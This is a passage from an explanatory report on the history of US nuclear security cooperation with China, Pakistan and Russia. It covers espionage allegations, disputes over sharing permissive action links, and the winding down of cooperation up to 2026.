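The subject also mattered less to the academy than to the Americans. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The Americans had picked a safe topic, but the academy's leaders cared more about maintaining warheads and about basic science.

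### What the Cox Report alleged

In 1998 Representative Christopher Cox's committee began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it expanded the investigation to include security at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA a classified Chinese document with information about the W-88, a warhead carried by American submarines.

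The House Select Committee released a declassified version of its report in May 1999. The committee alleged that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that China's design information was now "on a par with our own". In its chapter on the laboratories, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), the committee judged that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" not been rooted out. It also presented the scientific exchanges as a way for secrets to reach China.

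The Chinese government responded on 31 May with a televised demonstration in which a "professional Web surfer" in Beijing downloaded technical details of American warheads from a public website (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). This proved that a good deal of information was available to anyone, but it didn't rule out Chinese espionage.

A more careful rebuttal came from Stanford University in December, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which found a number of factual errors in the committee's claims. The committee said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, which is designed to kill mainly with radiation, but the country had deployed three types. Some of the computer programs that China had supposedly acquired were reactor engineering codes available worldwide. The committee also claimed that China's whole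 civilian economy existed to support its military, but it based this on a policy that applied only to defense industry factories, which employed about 7 percent of the workers in state industry.

The critics mainly complained that the report did not show how much China had learned by spying and how much from publications or its own research. The committee gave details for only two of the seven warheads, and the evidence on the W-88 came from a single informant whose motives were unclear.

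But the critics could not rule out the theft. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the government's damage assessment and concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its program. The panel thought China had used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. Knowing which approaches were worth pursuing would have saved time, as France had hoped negative guidance would.

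Some of the Stanford group's predictions turned out to be wrong. China had stopped testing, so Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the group's chapter on nuclear weapons, doubted that it would deploy a new generation of warheads. He gave too little weight to the tests China had just finished, which had already proved smaller and lighter designs. Hecker estimates that China now has perhaps 600 warheads. The committee was right that China was preparing to modernize, but this does not show that stolen secrets made the modernization possible.

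### The case against Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that the laboratory had fired Wen Ho Lee, who was born in Taiwan. In December prosecutors charged him with copying large amounts of restricted information to an insecure computer. They never charged him with giving it to China, but they persuaded a judge that releasing him would gravely threaten the nuclear balance, and he spent months in solitary confinement.

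The case ended in September 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to only one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge released him with an apology. The *Times* then admitted that it had not been skeptical enough of its government sources.

Lee did break security rules. Hecker, who ran the laboratory for much of Lee's career, considers the violations egregious and thinks the single count understated them. The Stanford group doubted that the computer programs Lee copied would have helped China much, because such programs are incomplete and hard to interpret. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has proved that he passed anything to China.

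### Did the exchanges leak secrets?

The official program is an unlikely source of the W-88 leak, because the Congressional Research Service's *China* dates the suspected loss to the 1980s and the joint projects began only in 1997. By then counterintelligence officers were overseeing the exchanges, and no approved topic came close to warhead design. The Stanford group found no evidence that the program had helped Chinese weapons. One of its members, Marco Di Capua, was responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, so he was defending work close to his own. But the committee had not produced any such evidence either.

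The many looser contacts outside the program are harder to clear of suspicion. The Wisconsin Project (2017), a group that tracks weapons proliferation, reports that the number of Chinese visitors to the weapons laboratories rose from 67 a year in 1988 to 488 by 1997. It also cites congressional auditors who found that people with links to foreign intelligence services were getting in without officials knowing of those links beforehand. A US government statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute (1999), mentions a former Los Alamos scientist who pleaded guilty in 1997 to providing nuclear information to China.

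American scientists could also reveal sensitive information while visiting China. The journalist Dan Stober told PBS that Chinese hosts collected information mostly through long conversations with their guests over weeks of tours and banquets. A tired visitor might confirm that an idea was on the right track without realizing that this disclosed anything.

Hecker thinks the Chinese wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted any particular secret. They saw how the Americans tied research to universities and tested computer programs against experiments, and the academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Classification rules do little to protect this kind of tacit knowledge. Hecker uses the argument to rebut the charge that China succeeded simply by stealing, but it also gives the skeptics some support, because visits could strengthen a rival's weapons program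 without anyone revealing a secret. The official exchanges were probably too small to have contributed much. China could learn far more from the thousands of its students who attended American universities, some of whom came home to work on weapons.

### Cooperation after 1999

In February 1999, after the main findings of the Cox Report became public, Chinese officials postponed joint work on verifying a test ban. They soon cut off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories. American agencies and Congress were also discouraging such contact.

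Hu Side told Hecker in 2004 that he wanted to resume the exchanges. But General Qian insisted on a letter from a senior American official saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons side of the Energy Department, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The wording mattered to Qian and Hu because many people in China had believed the Cox Report. Scientists who had been national heroes found that even their friends and relatives thought they had copied American designs.

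The two countries continued to cooperate through China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues. In January 2011 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build a nuclear security training center in Beijing. The center opened in 2016 and trains people to protect nuclear material, according to Simon Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The governments also worked together to convert small Chinese-built research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. Engineers converted one near Beijing in 2016, and then others in Ghana and Nigeria, which sent their old fuel back to China.

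It is unclear how much any of this improved security at Chinese weapons sites. Hecker believes that the academy learned from the civilian institutes and that protection improved everywhere. But he concedes that the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost their direct contacts there.

Resuming laboratory exchanges was still a sensitive subject in 2014, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker, by then at Stanford, ran unofficial workshops in Beijing with Chinese weapons analysts on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. In 2026 he described the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". He saw little support for it in Washington, where a recent congressional report had accused the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research.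 China's weapons scientists had meanwhile kept working with Russia. In 2020 the head of the academy sent medical supplies to the Russian weapons laboratories, with a letter about their long cooperation and deep friendship.

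## Nuclear security assistance to Pakistan

American officials debated giving Pakistan coded locks (PALs) much as they had debated giving them to China, and again decided not to share them. But this time they also paid for a secret program to protect Pakistan's weapons. The NPT, which had been a weak reason for refusing China, was a stronger reason for refusing Pakistan because the treaty counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

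### Why Washington was worried

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, before it had a finished system for controlling them. *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary, 2010) describes the delay. By that autumn a general, Khalid Kidwai, had largely worked out a command structure, but the army then changed its chief, and officials argued over who would sit on the top committees. They had not settled this by October 1999, when the army under General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government. In February 2000 the new government approved the National Command Authority, a group of political and military leaders in charge of nuclear weapons, and the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal. Kidwai became head of the division.

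By then Pakistan had fought India at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2016), former Clinton administration officials say the Pakistani military began preparing nuclear missiles during the fighting. A former official of the Strategic Plans Division disputes this.

In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. They discussed bomb design, the facilities a weapons program needs, and devices that scatter radioactive material. Mahmood had been demoted in 1999, partly for his extreme views, and then retired early. After American officials told Pakistan's leaders about the contacts, the authorities questioned both men and put them under house arrest, but never charged them. Little is known about how much al-Qaeda learned. Physical security such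 as locks and fences could not have prevented the meeting, because the two men needed to bring only their knowledge.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons urgent. Pakistan's leaders did not know whether the United States would bomb their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban, and Musharraf reportedly ordered the weapons moved to at least six new secret locations. The move was partly meant to hide the weapons from the United States, which was offering that autumn to help guard them.

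### What the United States gave

Secretary of State Colin Powell offered Pakistan the nuclear security assistance. Sanger and Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on the program in six years. Much of it paid for fences, surveillance systems and equipment to track nuclear material that left secure areas. Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Pakistani staff trained in the United States, which also put money into a training center in Pakistan that was supposed to be running in 2007 but was far from complete.

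The Energy and State departments drew heavily on their experience in Russia but had far less to spend. The Pakistan program cost about $17 million a year, while the laboratories' work on guarding Russian nuclear material had a budget of $45 million in 1996.

Pakistani officials describe more limited assistance. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported the Foreign Office's response, which described "rudimentary training" and basic equipment for catching smugglers at ports and other exit points. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, Feroz Hassan Khan, a former director in the Strategic Plans Division, writes that the division accepted training but declined transfers of technology, which it considered intrusive. He is probably using "technology" narrowly, since he also mentions American help with screening equipment at border crossings. The Center for American Progress describes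 American-supported radiation monitors at Port Qasim in Karachi and a Pakistani station that monitors their alarms.

The two versions had different audiences. American officials wanted to show that they had done something about a frightening problem, while Pakistani officials had to convince their public that no foreigner had got near the weapons.

The Bush administration withheld PALs. None of these accounts mentions environmental sensing devices (ESDs), which would have raised similar problems because an ESD has to work inside the warhead and suit the missile that carries it.

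### Would a lock have broken the treaty?

American officials debated sharing warhead security technology with Pakistan in 1998 and again in 2001. Both times weapons scientists favored it, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would be illegal. In 2001 a legal analysis found that giving Pakistan's weapons program even protective gear would violate international and American law.

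Taken literally, this would also rule out a fence around a weapons store. The government presumably applied it only to the warhead itself, which would include a lock built into the bomb but not a fence around the site.

Article I of the NPT bars help to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. Supporters of sharing could say that Pakistan already had its own, and that a lock would not make them more numerous or powerful. This argument is good for a simple switch added to a finished weapon, but weaker for a lock deep inside the warhead. Pakistan was still making warheads, and American engineers who helped fit such a lock into new ones would have been taking part in their design.

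Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had passed on China's request for locks, dismissed the legal objections. "Lawyers say it's classified," he told Sanger and Broad. "That's nonsense." He had a point about secrecy, because a government can declassify its own information, as the United States and Russia had both done to speed up their cooperation. But the United States could not waive the treaty in the same way.

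Negative guidance, which France had sought, would not have solved the problem. Article I did not ban help to France, but it bans assisting Pakistan "in any way", which seems to include telling an engineer that a design is on the right track.

### Rewarding a country for getting the bomb

In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons. Offering to help secure them would have suggested that the United States had accepted them, and might have encouraged other governments to expect the same treatment.

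Agnew thought that anyone who "joins the club" should get help, and he named Iran as an example. But announcing such a policy in advance would remove one reason not to build a bomb. Before a country tests, the United States wants it to believe that it will get no help. After the test, refusing help leaves the weapons less safe, and the only benefit is that the next country may take the warning more seriously.

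The warning probably mattered little in Pakistan's case. Its leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. A State Department report that Kerr and Nikitin quote says decades of international pressure had "little direct impact" on India's or Pakistan's attitude to nuclear weapons. No government would endure that pressure just to get security equipment such as fences and goggles. If Pakistan got a reward, it was more likely the roughly $10 billion in other American aid that followed the 2001 attacks, which was mostly for fighting the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

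The refusal also came when Pakistan probably needed advice most. Between its first tests and early 2000, Pakistan had no settled command system and fought at Kargil, but the United States was then trying to get rid of the arsenal. By the time Washington gave up on that, Pakistan had set up its own organization and had new reasons to keep Americans away from it.

Clary describes a later form of the same dilemma. If a budget crisis forced Pakistan to cut guards' pay, foreign money could prevent a lapse in security, but it would also subsidize the weapons program.

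### Would locks have made the weapons readier to use?

Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist closely involved in building Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in 2013 that each was stored "in three to four different parts at three to four different locations". Nobody can fire a weapon in that state, so an electronic lock, known as a permissive action link (PAL), would add little protection against unauthorized use until the parts were assembled. American officials could therefore worry that locks would make Pakistan's generals more willing to keep assembled weapons near their missiles. Feroz Khan, writing from the Pakistani side, accepts that PALs can encourage a country to deploy and disperse its weapons.

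Kerr and Nikitin note that storing weapons unassembled may make it easier for a thief to remove the nuclear core, and that more storage sites mean more places to break in. A PAL would do little to prevent such theft. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) assume that each early Pakistani uranium warhead contains 15 to 18 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. A thief could try to use the uranium in another device, even if the PAL had ruined the original one.

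The better reply to the objection is that if Pakistan is going to assemble and move its weapons in a crisis anyway, it is better for them to have locks. Michael Krepon, an American specialist on South Asia, pointed out that India can find Pakistan's main bases with satellites, so Pakistan has to move weapons and launchers away from them when war threatens. Weapons on the road are harder to guard, and the people moving them have more opportunity to misuse them.

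So the case for a lock depends on whether having one would change what Pakistan does in peacetime. Pakistan's readiness was so low to begin with that even a small change for the worse could outweigh the lock's benefit in a crisis, and American officials had no good way to predict such a change.

### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. Their engineers could have checked that a lock opened with the right code, but proving that it did nothing else would have been much harder. Someone testing one code every second on a 12-digit lock would need more than 30,000 years to try every combination, and a hidden circuit might respond to some other signal.

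Pakistan had grounds to be suspicious of American help. At her confirmation hearing as secretary of state in 2005, Condoleezza Rice was asked what would happen to Pakistan's nuclear weapons after an Islamist coup. She answered that the United States had noted the problem and was "prepared to try to deal with it". The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said in 2010 that the United States had no intention of taking them over, but a secret way to disable the weapons would have been useful to anyone trying to seize them.

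Besides suspicion, there was a practical obstacle to sharing PALs. Feroz Khan says the recipient would have to share details of its weapon design for the transfer to work, and that no country does this. Pakistan wanted general ideas that its engineers could apply themselves. Khalid Banuri, an official of the Strategic Plans Division, said Pakistan accepted American "education and awareness, but in a completely non-intrusive way".

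Sharing only general ideas would have addressed the concern about a kill switch, since Pakistan would have built every part. It would also have eased the Americans' fear that sharing a real PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. But the Americans would not have known whether the resulting lock was any good, and general ideas would have helped least with the hardest part, the protection against tampering.

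Pakistani officials were often reluctant to show where or how they used even ordinary equipment, because they did not want to reveal the locations of their weapons or how much bomb fuel they were making. A former American official said of the program that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

This reluctance had a security reason as well as a political one. Pakistan relies heavily on keeping its storage sites secret, and strong fences and helicopters can reveal their location to an enemy. According to Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Department of Energy, Pakistan also moves weapons quietly rather than in heavily guarded convoys.

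Feroz Khan suggested installing American sensors on key bridges over the Indus and its tributaries, where they could detect stolen nuclear material in transit without revealing where it had come from.

### Pakistan's own controls

The Strategic Plans Division had a security force of 9,000 to 10,000 people by about 2010. An official said in 2015 that its security and intelligence divisions had more than 25,000 people. Kidwai estimated that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, of whom around 2,000 had "critical knowledge". The division checks their friends, families and political views every two years. Any procedure involving a weapon requires at least two people, and sometimes three.

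Pakistani officials have described their locks differently. Mubarakmand said in 2004 that every warhead had a code lock. Kidwai said in 2006 that Pakistan had the "functional equivalent" of the two-man rule and PALs. Later, Banuri and a colleague wrote only that no single person could operate a weapon. Clary points out that this is a much lower standard, because a rule requiring two officers would meet it even if they needed no code from their leaders. Ashley Tellis, an American specialist who often advised the government, believed that Pakistan could make simpler locks, which he compared to padlocks on containers, but he was less sure about locks built into the weapon.

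Kidwai argued that a country able to build nuclear weapons and cruise missiles could also build a permissive action link (PAL), which is far simpler. His argument is convincing for a basic coded switch but less so for advanced tamper protection, which took American designers decades to develop.

Outsiders have little means of checking whether the aid worked. Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, said in May 2009 that he was comfortable with the security of the weapons and "very satisfied" with the progress that American money had supported. The same month he told senators that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal. Mowatt-Larssen called the aid "money well spent" while admitting that the United States could see little of how Pakistan spent it. These officials had access to intelligence, so their confidence deserves some weight, but they had reasons not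 to alarm the public or offend an ally.

*"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, a letter published by the Arms Control Association, argued that Pakistan's assurances about its nuclear weapons called for caution because the country had been unable to protect its constitution from military coups or its leading politicians from being killed.

### The Khan network and the bin Laden raid

In 2004 it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had operated for years, including the first years of the American program. The guards at his laboratory answered to him, so fences could not have stopped him. Feroz Khan explains that Pakistan had designed its security to protect scientists from outside interference, and that program managers had no authority to question the scientists.

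Pakistan then put the laboratory's guards under the Strategic Plans Division and ended senior staff's exemption from screening. These changes were probably more useful than anything in the American shipments, and they cost little. The State Department reported in 2013 that it had no indication that the Pakistani government had supplied nuclear weapons material to anyone since the network shut down. American export control aid may have helped, but A. Q. Khan had sold technology while he was a government official, so stricter rules for companies would not have stopped him.

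Militants also attacked places linked to the arsenal. In August 2008 two suicide bombers killed 70 people outside the ordnance factories at Wah, where many analysts think Pakistan assembles warheads. Clary notes that the bombers struck crowds at the gates during a shift change, and that the Pakistani Taliban mentioned only conventional munitions when they claimed the attack. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the inner defenses would hold.

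In May 2011, American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling the Pakistani government beforehand. Pakistanis asked whether the United States or India could destroy their nuclear weapons in a similar raid, and the prime minister had to assure them that the weapons were well protected. The raid gave Pakistan another reason to hide its weapons from the United States, which had been helping to guard them.

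### Short-range weapons and the 2025 conflict

Pakistan has meanwhile built weapons that are harder to control. The Nasr is a short-range nuclear missile on a mobile launcher, meant to deter India from a quick conventional invasion. To do that, it has to be near the fighting early, so officers may be under pressure to assemble the warheads and spread them out. Kristensen and colleagues write that American assessments of the arsenal's security shifted from confidence to concern, particularly because of these weapons. By 2025 the arsenal had about 170 warheads.

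Pakistan developed the Nasr missile without American locks, so withholding them did not keep its forces in the relaxed state that American officials preferred. Kidwai said the missile was a response to Indian war plans. But if Pakistan's own locks are as good as it says, they may have made its generals more comfortable with short-range weapons, as opponents of sharing had feared. The available evidence does not establish whether they did.

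In May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired conventional missiles at several Pakistani military bases. Repair contracts later showed damage at the Sargodha complex, which lies in and around the Kirana Hills, a site long associated with the nuclear program. Local videos suggested at least one explosion in the hills. India denied targeting the hills.

Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, but the defense minister said no meeting had taken place. *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani account (Akhtar, 2026), also says that none was convened. According to The Express Tribune (2025), an American intelligence assessment based on information up to 11 May found that Pakistan was maintaining the security of its nuclear materials and command system.

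The conflict showed a danger that the American program had not addressed. Fences and staff screening protect against thieves and disloyal insiders, but a missile could hit a storage site by mistake, or lead Pakistan's leaders to believe that India was trying to destroy their weapons. Moving the weapons more often would lower that risk but make them harder to guard.

American help has since dwindled. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable* dates the decline to 2018, when Washington suspended most security assistance. It credits American aid, American intelligence in Afghanistan and Pakistan's own controls with keeping the weapons from al-Qaeda. There is no public record of a theft, but nobody can say how much $100 million of equipment and training contributed to that. With less American aid and intelligence, Pakistan now depends more on its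 own controls. In 2025 it changed its constitution to create a new commander with nuclear responsibilities, and in 2026 it has been fighting a war with Afghanistan. In April al-Qaeda urged Pakistani soldiers to overthrow their leaders.

The article recommends reviving the nuclear security talks and, where possible, rebuilding American intelligence on the region's militants. Pakistani officers who suspected the first program was a cover for spying would probably suspect a second one too.

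## How American and Russian nuclear cooperation ended

Pakistan kept American specialists away from its warheads from the start. Russia let them into many of its nuclear sites for two decades, then shut them out in stages.

The agreement on warhead safety and security (WSSX) was the first to end. Russia chose not to extend it in 2005, according to PONARS Eurasia. A year later, a dispute over liability nearly ended the umbrella agreement for cooperative threat reduction (CTR), but the two governments renewed it until June 2013. In 2011 Russia announced that it would leave an international center in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists civilian work.

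### Russia declines to renew

In mid-2012 the Obama administration sent Moscow a draft extension of the umbrella agreement. Collina reports in *Nunn-Lugar Program’s Future Uncertain* that Senator Richard Lugar called the draft virtually identical to the existing text. Lugar expected Moscow to have problems with it because it did nothing about liability.

On 10 October the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it wanted "a more modern legal framework". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia now had much more money and wanted a "peer-to-peer" relationship (von Twickel, 2012, *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near*).

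American officials treated this as the start of a negotiation. Lugar had heard in Moscow in August that Russian officials wanted to amend the program, not end it. The United States wasn't planning to leave. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Uncooperative threat reduction* (2012) puts American spending on threat reduction in Russia at nearly $650 million that year.

The officials were partly right. On 14 June 2013, three days before the umbrella agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement. They attached it to a 2003 agreement under which European countries paid for nuclear cleanup in Russia. The State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013) lists the work that could continue, including protecting nuclear material, converting research reactors to safer fuel and dismantling submarines. Russia would finish destroying its missiles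 and chemical weapons at its own expense and take full responsibility for protecting its warheads.

Horner and Collina point out in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the Russian Defense Ministry was not among the agencies that would carry out the new agreement. American work at Russian warhead storage sites therefore ended nine months before Russia annexed Crimea.

### What Russia objected to

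The umbrella agreement shielded the American government and its contractors from almost all liability. If an American company had caused a fatal accident at a Russian missile base, Russia would have borne the cost. Under the new agreement, Russia could notify the United States of a claim and go to court if the two sides failed to agree within 90 days. The Defense Ministry left even though the negotiators had found an answer on liability, so liability was probably not its main reason for leaving.

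Russian reluctance to open secret sites is a better explanation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russian officials seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military facilities, even if that meant losing American money. Alexander Khramchikhin, a military analyst in Moscow, thought the fear of exposure was exaggerated. He said real secrets got out only through "treason or stupidity".

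Russia had accepted American visitors and one-sided liability rules for twenty years. The big change was that by 2012 it had enough income to pay for the work itself, though not everyone in the government wanted to. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, a Defense Ministry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the American money would cost $300–400 million a year. The ministry's arms program had set nothing aside for this. The day before the Foreign Ministry's announcement, about 4,000 tonnes of munitions blew up at an army base in the Urals. Prosecutors blamed soldiers' cigarettes, and a Russian newspaper suggested that it was a bad time for Russia to say it could manage without help.

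Russian officials also disliked being treated as recipients of charity. That same month the government closed the Moscow operations of USAID, the American aid agency, and told UNICEF to end its programs in Russia. Ryabkov denied any connection and said that Russia had considered leaving the threat reduction program in 2006. This suggests that the resentment was at least six years old, so his denial doesn't support a purely practical motive. Most plausibly, Russia had long disliked the terms and left the military projects once it could afford to.

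### An agreement between equals

Three months after the umbrella agreement expired, the United States and Russia signed a new one that gave Russia the equality Ryabkov had asked for. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, signed it in Vienna on 16 September 2013. The *Agreement on Cooperation in Nuclear- and Energy-Related Scientific Research and Development* (2013) required each country to pay its own costs. A joint committee would make decisions by consensus. Neither side could transfer information that its own government considered secret.

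An annex listed the places each side might open for joint work. The Russian list included an explosives site at Sarov for research on magnetic generators, which were the subject of the first joint experiments in 1993. It also included a facility for checking whether a plutonium sample had particular attributes. The Americans offered similar explosives facilities at Los Alamos and a laboratory for verifying warheads. Visitors would still need written approval in advance. The Energy Department also mentioned possible work on defending the Earth from asteroids. The New York Times' *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Stalls as Tensions Over Ukraine Rise* (2014) explains that this referred to a proposal to aim a recycled nuclear warhead at an asteroid.

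### The break after Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and within weeks the US Energy Department suspended much of the scientific cooperation. According to a Russian newspaper quoted in Interfax's *U.S. Energy Dept shuts out Russian physicists*, a letter of 7 April barred Russian citizens from the department's facilities indefinitely, although those already there could stay. American employees could no longer travel to Russia except on matters of nuclear security, weapons of mass destruction or "top-level national interests". Rosatom called the suspension wrong and accused the Americans of politicizing nuclear energy.

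The Americans had therefore stopped the science and kept the security work, the reverse of what Russia wanted. According to Hecker, Russia had lost interest in security projects at its own sites but welcomed joint work on science and civilian nuclear energy. Each government felt free to withhold the cooperation that the other wanted most.

Russia Matters, a Harvard website, dates the formal break to November 2014, when Russia refused to approve new nuclear security projects. On 16 December, after meetings in Moscow, officials from both countries signed a three-page document that ended most of the remaining work as of 1 January. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015), the public did not learn of this until the Boston Globe reported it in January. According to UpNorth's *Russia discontinues cooperation with US to secure nuclear materials*,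 the decision stopped security upgrades in some of Russia's closed nuclear cities and at 18 civilian sites.

Some members of Congress had also wanted to end the cooperation. In 2014 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have cut off funding until Russian forces left the occupied parts of Ukraine and Russia complied with two arms control treaties. The final law dropped these conditions and required work on protecting nuclear material in Russia to finish by 2018. For the 2016 fiscal year, Congress banned contracts with Russia and assistance to it unless the energy secretary issued a waiver. Russia had refused the help by then, so the ban did not cause the break. It would make resuming the old kind of program harder, but it would probably not prevent meetings at which each side paid its own costs.

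### How much was already settled before Crimea?

The military part of the cooperation ended before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia had decided to keep Americans out of its missile and warhead sites, and by 2013 much of the planned work there was complete. Thomas Moore, a former member of Lugar's staff, said in June 2013 that the program "was going to end sometime, and now it has".

Civilian cooperation was still under way. The American program for protecting nuclear material had spent about $300 million in Russia in 2012, almost half of all US threat reduction spending there, and the 2013 agreement let most of this kind of work continue. In September 2013 the two governments negotiated a list of laboratories to open to each other, which they probably would not have done if both had already decided to stop.

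The 2014 crisis over Russia's annexation of Crimea ended American funding for Russian fences and detectors somewhat early. The funding would probably have ended within a few years anyway, because Russia had become richer and disliked being a recipient. The two countries might then have continued with joint research and visits as equals, but the crisis ended that new arrangement before it had really started.

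The Russian government's explanation supports part of this. When it terminated an agreement on converting research reactors in October 2016, it cited the American suspension of April 2014, but it also said that the work was largely complete, a reason that would have applied even without the crisis.

### What was left unfinished

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* in January 2015 that American-funded work had stopped throughout Russia's nuclear weapons complex and at every plant that processed nuclear material in bulk. Bulk plants are among the hardest places to guard, because a worker can take a little powder or liquid at a time and the loss may fall within the measurement error. For example, a plant that handled ten tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.1 percent could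 lose 10 kilograms without the loss clearly showing up in its accounts.

The main upgrades at warhead sites were complete, but much of the planned training, testing and maintenance never took place. Without that work, upgrades can lose their value as detectors break and guards forget procedures.

A few projects continued into 2015. Americans were still helping to return Russian-supplied bomb-grade uranium from other countries, strengthen Russian regulations, and protect a handful of sites that belonged to neither Rosatom nor the Defense Ministry. The largest of these sites was the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

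The United States also lost Russian help when cooperation ended. In the 1990s, Russian specialists had found a serious bug in American software for tracking nuclear material. The bug could make some of the material disappear from the records.

Bunn judged that Russian nuclear security in 2015 was dramatically better than in the 1990s but still had weaknesses that thieves might exploit. Outsiders have found it much harder to judge since then, because Americans lost their reason to visit when the projects ended. The Arms Control Association doubted whether Russia would be willing and able to maintain all the American-funded equipment, and there is little public evidence of whether it has.

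### Plutonium and the suspensions of 2016

In October 2016 Russia suspended or ended three more agreements within a few days. The most important was a deal from 2000 under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for 17,000 weapons at 4 kilograms each.

The dispute was partly technical. Both countries had planned to turn their plutonium into reactor fuel, but the estimated lifetime cost of the American program had risen from $30 billion to at least $50 billion. The Obama administration wanted to dilute the American plutonium and dispose of it as waste instead. Russian officials said this required their consent and worried that the United States might later recover the plutonium for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, some American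 experts answered that mixing the plutonium with a lower-grade kind would change it irreversibly.

But President Vladimir Putin set mainly political conditions for returning to the agreement. He wanted changes to NATO's forces, an end to sanctions and compensation for the damage the sanctions had done.

Russia also ended the reactor conversion agreement and suspended the 2013 research agreement. Neither step changed much, since the conversion work had already stopped and the research agreement had been frozen for two years. The Russian government said it was suspending the research agreement instead of ending it so that the two countries could resume work if relations improved, according to *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.

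In October 2025 Putin signed a law that withdrew Russia from the plutonium agreement altogether. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) notes that his 2016 decree also barred any military use of Russia's 34 tonnes, and that this ban appears to remain in force. However, Americans cannot check whether Russia is complying.

### Contact since New START expired

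The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, mainly blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits temporarily, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

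*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

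In November, the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement is general enough that it could eventually cover warhead safety or the protection of nuclear material. So far there is no public sign that the weapons laboratories have resumed joint work.

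### Did the scientists' trust survive?

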